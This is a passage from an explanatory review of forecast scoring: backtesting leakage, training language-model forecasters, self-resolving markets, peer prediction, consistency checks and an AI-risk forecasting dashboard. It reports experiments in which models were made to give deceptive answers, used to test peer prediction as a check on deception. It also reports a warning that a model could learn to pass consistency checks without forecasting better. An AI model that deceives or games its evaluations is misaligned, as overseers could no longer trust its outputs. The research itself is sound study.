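This depends on the bonus being the same at every level of confidence. If a correct answer earned a bonus of q instead of 1, the expected reward would be 3pq − q², which is highest when the model reports q = 1.5p. A model that believed its answer had a 40% chance of being correct would then report 60%.

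Even the sound version elicits only one answer and its probability, so it gives no information about the forecaster's second choice. It also rewards honest reporting only of the probability that the grader will accept the answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. Chandak and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether an answer matched the recorded one, and estimated that the model's decisions were right at least 95% of the time.

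### Training on the past

Developers can avoid waiting for questions to resolve by training and testing a model on past events that it does not know about. Testing this way is called backtesting. It fails if the answer reaches the model some other way, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens.

Selecting only questions that have already resolved can reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. They recommend keeping only questions for which every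 possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Questions written from news articles can contain the answer. Chandak and colleagues had one model write questions from about 248,000 articles and another select the best. More than 40% of the selected questions included the answer, despite instructions not to include it. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question instead of reasoning about the event. After rewriting and filtering, the researchers published the remaining 52,183 questions as OpenForesight.

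Search engines also leak information about later events, even when results are limited by date. Websites update pages without changing the publication date, and today's ranking algorithms reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Removing pages with the wrong date cannot correct the ranking of the others.

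Many researchers therefore use a frozen collection of documents. *FutureSim* (2026) replays events day by day from a store of 7.36 million news articles, because its developers found errors in the date filters of a commercial search service. The benchmark Bench to the Future likewise pairs resolved questions with evidence collected in advance. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out a drawback of this approach, that the model cannot search the live web as a working forecaster would. As a further precaution, Chandak and colleagues withheld all articles from the month before each question resolved, and retrieved articles still improved accuracy by 9% to 18%.

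Finally, the model's original training data may already contain the answers. Developers often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which this data supposedly ends, but Paleka and colleagues warn that the data may include later events. The only safe limit is the model's release date. Future-as-Label does not meet that standard, because its training questions start in July 2024 and its test questions in February 2025, but Qwen3 came out in April 2025 with no official cutoff. Chandak and colleagues report that Qwen3 usually treats events of 2024 as still to come, which is evidence against leakage but not proof. The untrained model had the same information, so leakage would not automatically favour the trained one, but training could have taught it to rely on that information. AlphaBet's training forecasts all date from after the release of its base model, GLM-4.5-Air.

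Training on a sequence of past events creates another difficulty, because a model that has just learned who won an election can use that fact to forecast who won an earlier primary. Putting the events in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues argue that the model then practises only short-range forecasting, because it already knows about events up to shortly before the one it is forecasting. Chandak and colleagues tried both date order and random order and found no notable difference.

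### Training as answers arrive

Live training avoids most of these leaks, as ForecastBench and FutureEval do. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects questions from 72 websites. Each day it selects 500 questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F on a given date. At 8 p.m. the model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question, which the system stores with their reasoning. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up the answers, calculates each forecast's Brier score and updates the model.

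Han and colleagues trained three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. They saved a copy of each model every day and tested all the copies on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved with each day of training. This shows that delayed rewards can train a model, but 500 questions from one day are a narrow test, since many of their answers may be linked.

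About 36% of the questions had no usable answer after a day, because a website was late to publish it or the event was postponed. The system discards these questions, which can bias the training. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and the source confirms 80% of occurrences on time but only 48% of non-occurrences. Then 36% of the questions drop out, and the event happened in 62.5% of those that remain. Training with a strictly proper score would lead the model to report 62.5%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that discarding late answers wastes useful feedback, and they leave longer delays to future work.

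### Several forecasts of one event

AlphaBet gets more training out of each outcome by having the model forecast the same event on several dates. It used 1,028 Polymarket events and 3,965 combinations of event and date. On each date, the model can search only the news available by then. Each forecast receives a Brier score against the final outcome, even if the evidence at the time pointed the other way. The model still gets the best score on average by reporting the probability that the evidence available on that date supports.

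Training on several dates per event lowered the Brier score on new events to 0.626, compared with 0.668 for training on one date per event and 0.731 for the untrained model. The improvement over single-date training was largest for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead (0.072) and smallest in the last three days (0.017). However, all the forecasts for an event share one outcome, so if that outcome was surprising, they are all misleading in the same direction.

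The model can improve by finding better evidence or by drawing better conclusions from it. AlphaBet's developers tested these separately by giving the articles that each version had found to several models that could not search. These readers' Brier scores were only 0.011 to 0.016 lower with the trained version's articles than with the untrained version's. When the articles stayed the same, replacing the untrained reader with the trained one lowered the score by about 0.06. Most of the benefit therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next did not help, possibly because each date had its own reward, so the model got no credit for writing a note that improved later forecasts.

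### What the model gets to practise

FutureWorld's training questions resolve the next day, Future-as-Label's resolve within days or weeks, and AlphaBet's training forecasts have a median horizon of eight days. Training therefore rewards accuracy on events that resolve quickly and leave a clear public record. The skills models learn this way may carry over to other questions, but the evidence is mixed. FutureWorld's models were trained only on yes/no questions and also improved on multiple-choice and numerical ones. Chandak and colleagues found much less transfer. Training on 20,000 yes/no questions hardly improved the model's score on open-ended questions, while training on 20,000 open-ended questions clearly improved it.

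Forecasts of distant events could be checked only for consistency with each other. On questions that resolve as late as 2028, training made the model more consistent overall, but worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. Consistent forecasts can all be wrong, so the overall improvement is weak evidence of skill at long range.

Training on past events does not remove the limit on forecast horizons. The forecast date has to fall after the model's knowledge ends, and the outcome has to be known before training begins, so no horizon can be longer than the time between the two. A model whose knowledge ends a year before training can practise forecasts of at most one year. To practise ten-year forecasts, a model would have to know nothing of the past decade and learn from the few questions that someone can now resolve.

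## Self-resolving markets: paying for forecasts when no outcome will come

Some questions will never resolve. In spring 2020, for example, US officials might have asked how likely it was that an immediate national mask mandate would save at least 50,000 lives. The answer depends on how many people would have died under the policy that wasn't chosen, which nobody can observe.

Other questions can be answered, but finding every answer would be too expensive, such as whether each of a hundred published experiments would replicate. Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that an organizer can still use a strictly proper scoring rule here. If the organizer repeats ten of the experiments, chosen at random, and scores only those forecasts, everyone's expected score falls to a tenth, but honest forecasts still maximize it. The mask mandate question has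 no outcomes to sample, so the organizer can only compare forecasts with each other.

The simplest way to pay for forecasts that will never be resolved is to pay people for agreeing. In a computer game from 2004, two players labelled the same picture and scored when their labels matched. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx but does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. Paying for agreement therefore gives people a reason to withhold information that only they have.

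### How the market works

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to solve this problem by comparing each forecaster with someone who has seen more evidence. Their market runs as follows:

1. The organizer announces a starting probability, such as 50%.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, combines them with any private information, and reports a new probability.
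3. After each report, the organizer ends the market with a fixed probability α.
4. The organizer pays the last k forecasters a flat fee and scores everyone else against the final report.

A forecaster who moves the probability from p to q, in a market whose final report is r, receives

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the improvement in the logarithmic score, averaged as if the event had probability r. Someone who moves the market from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 if the final report is 80%, and loses 0.17 if it is 40%.

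The expected payment is highest when q equals the forecaster's own expectation of r. So honest reporting maximizes the expected payment only if forecasters expect the final report to match their own belief on average. They should expect this if later forecasters believe their reports and update on them correctly. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% knows that later evidence may move the market either way, but if they expected it to move the market up or down on average, they would already have changed their estimate.

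With α at 2% and k at 10, the market averages 50 reports, and each forecaster has an 18% chance of being among the last ten. When forecasters report, they don't know whether they will receive the flat fee or a score.

### Why the last forecasters receive a flat fee

A forecaster can earn more by lying if the final forecaster knows too little. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market stands at 50%, and a forecaster has a private clue that leads to a belief of either 49% or, rarely, 99%. In this case the forecaster believes 49%, and only one person, who knows almost nothing, will report afterwards. An honest report earns practically nothing. If the forecaster claims 99%, the next person believes it and also reports about 99%, which earns the forecaster 0.64.

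The lie becomes unprofitable when enough people with their own evidence report later. Suppose each of them has an independent clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The liar then expects to gain 0.62 if one such person follows and 0.06 if eight do, but to lose 0.05 if nine do. With unlimited later evidence, the final report would settle on the truth whatever the liar said, and the expected loss would be 1.66. An honest report has a tiny positive expected payment in every case. The organizer therefore needs to set a large enough k, where k is the minimum number of people who report after anyone who receives a score.

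Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, which means that nobody expects to gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest and believes the earlier reports. The proof needs five assumptions:

- All forecasters are rational and care only about their expected payment, and they all know this about each other.
- They start from the same prior beliefs, and they all know this too.
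- Different clues lead to different beliefs, so that others can work out a forecaster's clue from the report.
- The clues are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed.
- There are limits on how weak or how decisive any clue can be.

The first four are standard in the theory of ordinary prediction markets. The fifth ensures that later evidence adds up quickly enough to outweigh a lie. When clues are right 70% of the time, the proof's upper limit on a lie's influence halves with about every eight further reports. But independence is hard to achieve in practice. If twenty economists have all read the same study of masks, their reports contain much less evidence than the proof assumes.

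### Older designs

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the original peer-prediction method, which corrects for some answers being more common than others. Suppose everyone starts with a 10% belief that a policy worked, and each person has a clue that is right 70% of the time. Someone with a "yes" clue then believes there is a 21% chance that the policy worked and a 38% chance that another person's clue is also "yes". If the organizer paid for simple agreement, this person would expect to earn more by answering "no".

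In peer prediction, the organizer turns each answer into a forecast of another person's answer and scores it with a proper rule. For example, "yes" becomes a 38% forecast that the other person will say "yes", and "no" becomes a 32% forecast. If the person answering believes the chance is 38%, "yes" has the better expected score. The incentive is weak because answering "no" adds only 0.004 to the expected Brier loss. The organizer also has to know everyone's prior beliefs and how clues change them, which Lehmann considers unlikely in most applications.

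Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes this requirement by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

ln(share of people who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. If 40% of people say "yes" and the average prediction was 30%, each "yes" earns 0.29, even though most people said "no". If the predictions for "no" averaged 70%, each "no" loses 0.15.

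Answers score higher when they are more common than people predicted. This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In the policy example, those with a "yes" clue predict that 38% will say "yes", and the others predict 32%. Someone with a "yes" clue therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, and someone with a "no" clue expects the same of "no". The proof again assumes shared prior beliefs, and also assumes many respondents.

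Karger, Monrad and colleagues, in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), divide forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and pay each forecaster according to how close they come to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to be well informed and careful, their best guess at its median is their best guess at the truth. In one trial, two teams of a dozen estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, also proposes reciprocal scoring for forecasts of catastrophe.

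### Agreement without truth

All these designs have equilibria besides honesty. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their forecasts match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer while the others kept theirs would lose the prize.

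They reply that one forecaster known to work hard can rule out the lazy answers, because the others can match that forecaster only by working hard too. But they assume that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, and that answer could still be wrong. If both teams rely on the same faulty model of pandemics, a forecaster who spots the fault will lose money by correcting for it.

Private information raises a similar problem. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language has little reason to use it if the other team has missed it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Large teams don't solve the problem for facts that only one person could know.

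Srinivasan and colleagues reply that their market pays nothing to a forecaster who merely repeats the previous report, because q then equals p. But the first forecaster can still profit by moving the market to whatever number the group has agreed on. Forecasters could also swap the meanings of "yes" and "no", reporting 30% when they believe 70%. In a market that starts at 50%, this would pay exactly as much as honest reporting. The designers consider such equilibria less plausible than the honest one.

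The market is easier to exploit if the organizer scores each report against the one a fixed, even number of places later, because forecasters can then earn unlimited payments by alternating between 0% and 100%. Scoring everyone against the same final report prevents this, because one person's gain from moving the market becomes the next person's loss from moving it back. If the market starts at 50%, the scored payments then can't total more than 0.69.

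### What happened when people tried it

Lehmann recounts that in the first experiment on peer prediction, by Gao and colleagues in 2014, online workers played a simple version over many rounds and quickly coordinated on false reports that paid better. Workers who received a flat fee were more honest. Cheating was easy because players saw the possible payments and could learn from round to round. Telling the truth also took no effort, so the experiment could not show whether the payments would motivate people to do research.

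The Bayesian truth serum has done better. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognized, a third of them invented. People who were told their scores would reward honesty claimed to recognize fewer invented items than the control group did, but about as many real ones. This held even when they were also paid 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize.

Lehmann objects that most such studies test the effect of telling people that honesty is rewarded, not the scoring formula itself, since people may just take the researcher's word for it. One of Weaver and Prelec's later experiments avoids this problem by showing participants their scores without explanation. They claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that they were learning from the scores. Even so, people already know whether they recognize a name, whereas a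 forecaster has to find things out.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on forecasts. They asked 1,284 people ten questions that resolved within four weeks, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. The table shows each group's median error on a standardized scale, where lower is better.

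| Incentive | Error of central estimate | Error of full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| None | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat having no incentive. It did about as well as ordinary scoring on central estimates (p = 0.40) and slightly worse on the full range (p = 0.03). But participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel they had good reason to think was more accurate than they were, rather than each other's forecasts. Lehmann notes that this gave them a stronger reason to be honest than predicting people of similar skill would have. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what two equally skilled teams would do.

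Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms and concludes that the evidence is too "sparse and weak" to recommend using them yet, largely because most are too complicated for participants to understand. Srinivasan and colleagues offer only theory for the self-resolving market and call empirical tests the most important next step.

### When the forecasters are copies of one model

An organizer could cheaply fill a market with copies of one language model, but the copies share training data and therefore make the same errors. Suppose ten copies all have the same clue, which is right 70% of the time. If they report in turn and each treats the earlier reports as independent evidence, a market that starts at 50% ends at 99.98%. The clue supports only 70%, so the market will end near certainty on the wrong answer 30% of the time. A copy that predicts this rise also has a reason to report nearly 100%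 immediately, since its payment depends on the final report.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models, using exam-style questions with known answers instead of forecasts. Several models answer a question, and a separate and often much weaker model, called the expert, estimates how likely each answer is. The score of answer A, measured against another model's answer B, is

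ln P(B | A) − ln P(B),

where P is the expert's probability. A scores well if reading it makes B easier to predict. The reasoning is that someone who understands a problem can often guess what others will say about it, including their mistakes.

In the training experiment, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

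A more capable expert did not help. With an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, peer prediction scores correlated at 0.19 with whether an answer was correct, compared with −0.02 for a direct judge of the same size. At 7 billion parameters, the correlations were −0.16 for peer prediction and 0.24 for the judge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. They recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth.

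They also varied how many of four copies of the same model were told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three. With a smaller expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

These experiments used copies that were instructed to deceive. They did not test what happens when every copy makes the same honest mistake, which is the more likely problem for forecasts. The formula is unlikely to catch such mistakes, because it gives a good score to a wrong answer that helps predict the same wrong answer from other copies. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 across areas of mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.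 Many forecasting questions, such as those about politics, are more like the subjects where the method failed than like mathematics.

### Checking forecasts against each other

An organizer can also test a single forecaster without any outcome or peers by asking related questions and checking whether the answers obey the laws of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election. If the forecaster will trade at those odds, a bettor can sell it one ticket on each party for 60 cents apiece, with each ticket paying $1 if its party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

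Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. They imagine a market that pays traders by the logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, a bettor can be sure of winning

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The profit is zero when a and b add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. It is nearly six times as large for 89% and 1%, which also miss 100% by ten percentage points, because the logarithmic score is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

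They used ten checks of this kind. For example, one requires the same answer to two wordings of a question, and another requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both. They tested language models from 2024 on questions that resolved that summer, and compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score. A correlation near 1 means that less consistent models were also less accurate.

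| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, questions from forecasting platforms | Correlation with Brier score, questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A or B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| B given A | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well. All ten checks together predicted it only slightly better than the exam, which has nothing to do with forecasting. Models that are better at one task tend to be better at others, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the correlation. They also left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, and warn that the selection of models was limited.

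Some checks reveal little, because a forecaster that answers 50% to everything can pass them. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and its answer stays the same when a question is reworded. It fails the conditional check because a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B given A imply a 25% chance of both, but it answers 50%. To pass that check, a forecaster has to keep track of how events depend on each other.

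Consistency checks compare forecasts only with each other, so they can't detect forecasts that are consistent but inaccurate. A forecaster that gives a bill a 90% chance of passing and a 10% chance of failing is exactly as consistent as one that gives it a 10% chance of passing and a 90% chance of failing.

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve a model's forecasts by replacing inconsistent answers with the consistent ones that a bettor would use against them. The model became more consistent on the checks they corrected for, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. The election example suggests why. Changing 60% and 60% to 50% and 50% lowers the average Brier loss only from 0.26 to 0.25, whoever wins, and adds no information about the election.

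The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in or before 2028, so that developers can compare long-range forecasters without waiting. They warn that a model trained on such checks could learn to pass them without forecasting better, and suggest having an adversary look for new checks the model is likely to fail.

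## The AIRO dashboard: forecasts of catastrophe up to 2100

Questions about global catastrophe have answers, but we may not learn them for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which four language models forecast such catastrophes. Each week, every model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

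The institute launched the dashboard in September 2026 with a post called *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The dashboard uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI capability, with at most one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four models' forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. Forecast horizons range from six months to 2100.

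A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and it counts as AI-caused if AI was the proximate cause. The table compares the models' forecasts from 10 September 2026 with those of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answered a similar question in May and June.

| Horizon | AI-caused, models | AI-caused, experts | Any cause, models | Any cause, experts |
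|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The median is 6%, so the other two models' forecasts must both be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5 is therefore closer to the human experts than to the other models.

If the risk is steady within each period, the medians imply an annual risk of about 0.14% from late 2027 to 2030, 0.29% from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% after that.

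Some of the gap between models and experts may reflect different views about how fast AI will advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The models' 6% is close to the experts' figure for rapid progress. The models' risk estimates also depend on how fast AI advances. When each model assumed that the best AI system of March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of that model's forecast, its estimate of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

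### Why the institute takes the forecasts seriously

The institute mainly argues that AI forecasting has improved along with other AI abilities and probably matches superforecasters on ForecastBench. It adds that models can answer far more questions than people can without tiring, and can update their forecasts every week as events unfold.

The launch post presents parity as only a partial reason to think that AI may now forecast as well as anyone can, and the project page calls automated forecasts a supplement to human ones. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the institute about a tournament on existential risk, is franker about the limits on what even skilled human forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events.

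Forecasts from four models are also not independent of each other. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with no time limit and no web access. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, their median was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect what people have written, as modified by the models' alignment training.

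This weakens the case for taking a median, because a median cancels errors only when they differ. Averaging four forecasts with independent errors cuts the variance of the error by 75%, but by only 15% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. AIRO's models can also search the web, so their forecasts may draw on the same expert surveys that people compare them with.

In Kauk's study, the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. More expensive models tend to be more capable, and AIRO always uses the highest-scoring models, so its figures could rise when the institute replaces a model, even if nothing else has changed.

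### Why waiting settles little

Suppose 2050 ends without an AI-caused catastrophe. The models' 6% forecast then has a Brier score of 0.0036, and the experts' 2% forecast scores 0.0004. The experts gave that outcome a 98% probability and the models gave it 94%, so the evidence favours the experts by 0.98/0.94, or about 1.04 to 1. Someone who began undecided between the two forecasts should end up 51% confident in the experts' forecast. To reach odds of 20 to 1, that person would need 72 independent questions like this one, all resolving "no".

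A safe outcome would do little to settle even much larger disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The first forecast is more than 160 times the second, but if no such catastrophe happens by 2100, the evidence will favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1.

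A catastrophe would be more informative, favouring a 6% forecast over a 2% forecast by 3 to 1, though both would score poorly, at 0.88 and 0.96. Most people would survive an event that killed 10% of the population, but they might have no working institute or records with which to score the forecasts, and extinction would leave nobody to score them.

Missing scorers also break the incentive to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has probability p and reports r. If anyone will calculate the Brier score only when extinction doesn't happen, the expected loss is

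(1 − p)r²,

which is lowest at r = 0 whatever p is. A forecaster who cares about the score should always rule extinction out, and will have a perfect record for as long as anyone can check it.

Even survivors with good records might disagree about the answer. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found past studies hard to learn from, partly because many old forecasts were too vague to judge. It adds that a precise forecast can also become uncheckable, for example if a government agency stops collecting the data. AIRO's 10% threshold is precise, but "proximate cause" leaves room for argument. If a terrorist group designed a virus with a chatbot's help, one judge might blame the AI and another the terrorists.

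AIRO also covers smaller disasters, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. These are more likely, and forecasts of them are easier to score. The median expert on the institute's panel gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. But a forecaster could forecast these smaller disasters well and still be wrong about how often they grow into something that kills hundreds of millions.

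### Does short-range skill carry over?

If the long forecasts can't be scored in time, the case for them depends on the short ones. The best test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote a summary with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The participants forecast events over the next few years and the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and AI up to 2100.

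Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Across all causes, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

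By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, and that both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but was not clearly better than extending the trend.

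The institute then checked whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was related to their forecasts of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If half of the variation in people's scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk forecasts would show up as about 0.14. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 can't be distinguished from chance. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what good short-range forecasters believe about 2100, which is useful if their skill carries over to long-range forecasts but not otherwise.

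Another approach is to look for early events that one camp expects and the other does not, since an event that both give a 30% chance favours neither if it happens. The institute's 22 disputants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. The tournament's results suggest that such questions are hard to find, because the participants most and least worried about AI showed, as a reader quoted from the report, "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators".

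The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only at long range. Karger and colleagues suggest that these participants may look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is less likely. But someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after 2040 would produce the same pattern.

Without feedback, simpler mistakes can also go unnoticed. In a public survey for the project, people who answered in odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought experts and superforecasters were probably less prone to this error. Forecasters would soon discover an error that large on questions that resolve every week.

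### Forecasts that waited 25 years

A few long-range forecasts have already resolved. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasts covered which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, whose borders would change.

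Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting border changes. Accuracy declined as forecasts extended further into the future, and it declined faster on topics where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts. So a short-range record can be some evidence of how accurate longer-range forecasts on the same topic will be.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge flaws in the study, including small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a faulty probability scale and too little time for forecasters to think. They also chose the questions to give forecasters "a sporting chance". Each kind of change had to occur in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years, and the list covered many countries, so both outcomes occurred. An AI-caused catastrophe has never happened, and there is only one planet to observe, so these conditions do not apply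 to it directly.

They also tested how much the results depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. When a forecast has only one outcome, as AIRO's does, a single chance event determines its entire score.

Forecasting over long horizons also requires compounding yearly risks correctly. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and the years are independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. Tetlock and colleagues point out that two mistakes can cancel. A forecaster who overestimates the risk over a short horizon but raises the estimate too little for longer ones may get a good score despite bad reasoning.

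### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of AI risk depend on forecasts of AI progress, and forecasters have repeatedly expected too little of it. In the 2022 tournament, participants gave these probabilities to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
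| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' errors on the four results are closer to one large error than to four, because language models improving faster than expected accounts for all of them. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results, which gives about 1 in 32,000, would be valid only if the results were independent.

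The error recurred in 2026. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading forecasters that summer gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow. One such miss proves little, but Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated its progress every year. He adds that some experts see no anomaly.

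This matters for AIRO because ForecastBench covers many subjects, so a model could match superforecasters there while sharing their blind spot about AI. Correcting that blind spot would probably raise the risk figures. If someone accepts the experts' figures of 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid progress, and considers only those two cases, raising the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75% doubles their forecast for 2050, from 2% to 4%. Events of the next few years can correct the chance of rapid progress, but they can't show whether the 1% and 5% figures were right.

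*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on such probabilities at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) instead advises officials to use forecasts to organize scenarios, without planning around any single probability. It recommends observable triggers for revising those scenarios, such as AI systems taking over more than half of AI research. Officials can check such a trigger within years, which is too soon to tell whether 2% or 6% was the better forecast.

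### Learning when the delays keep growing

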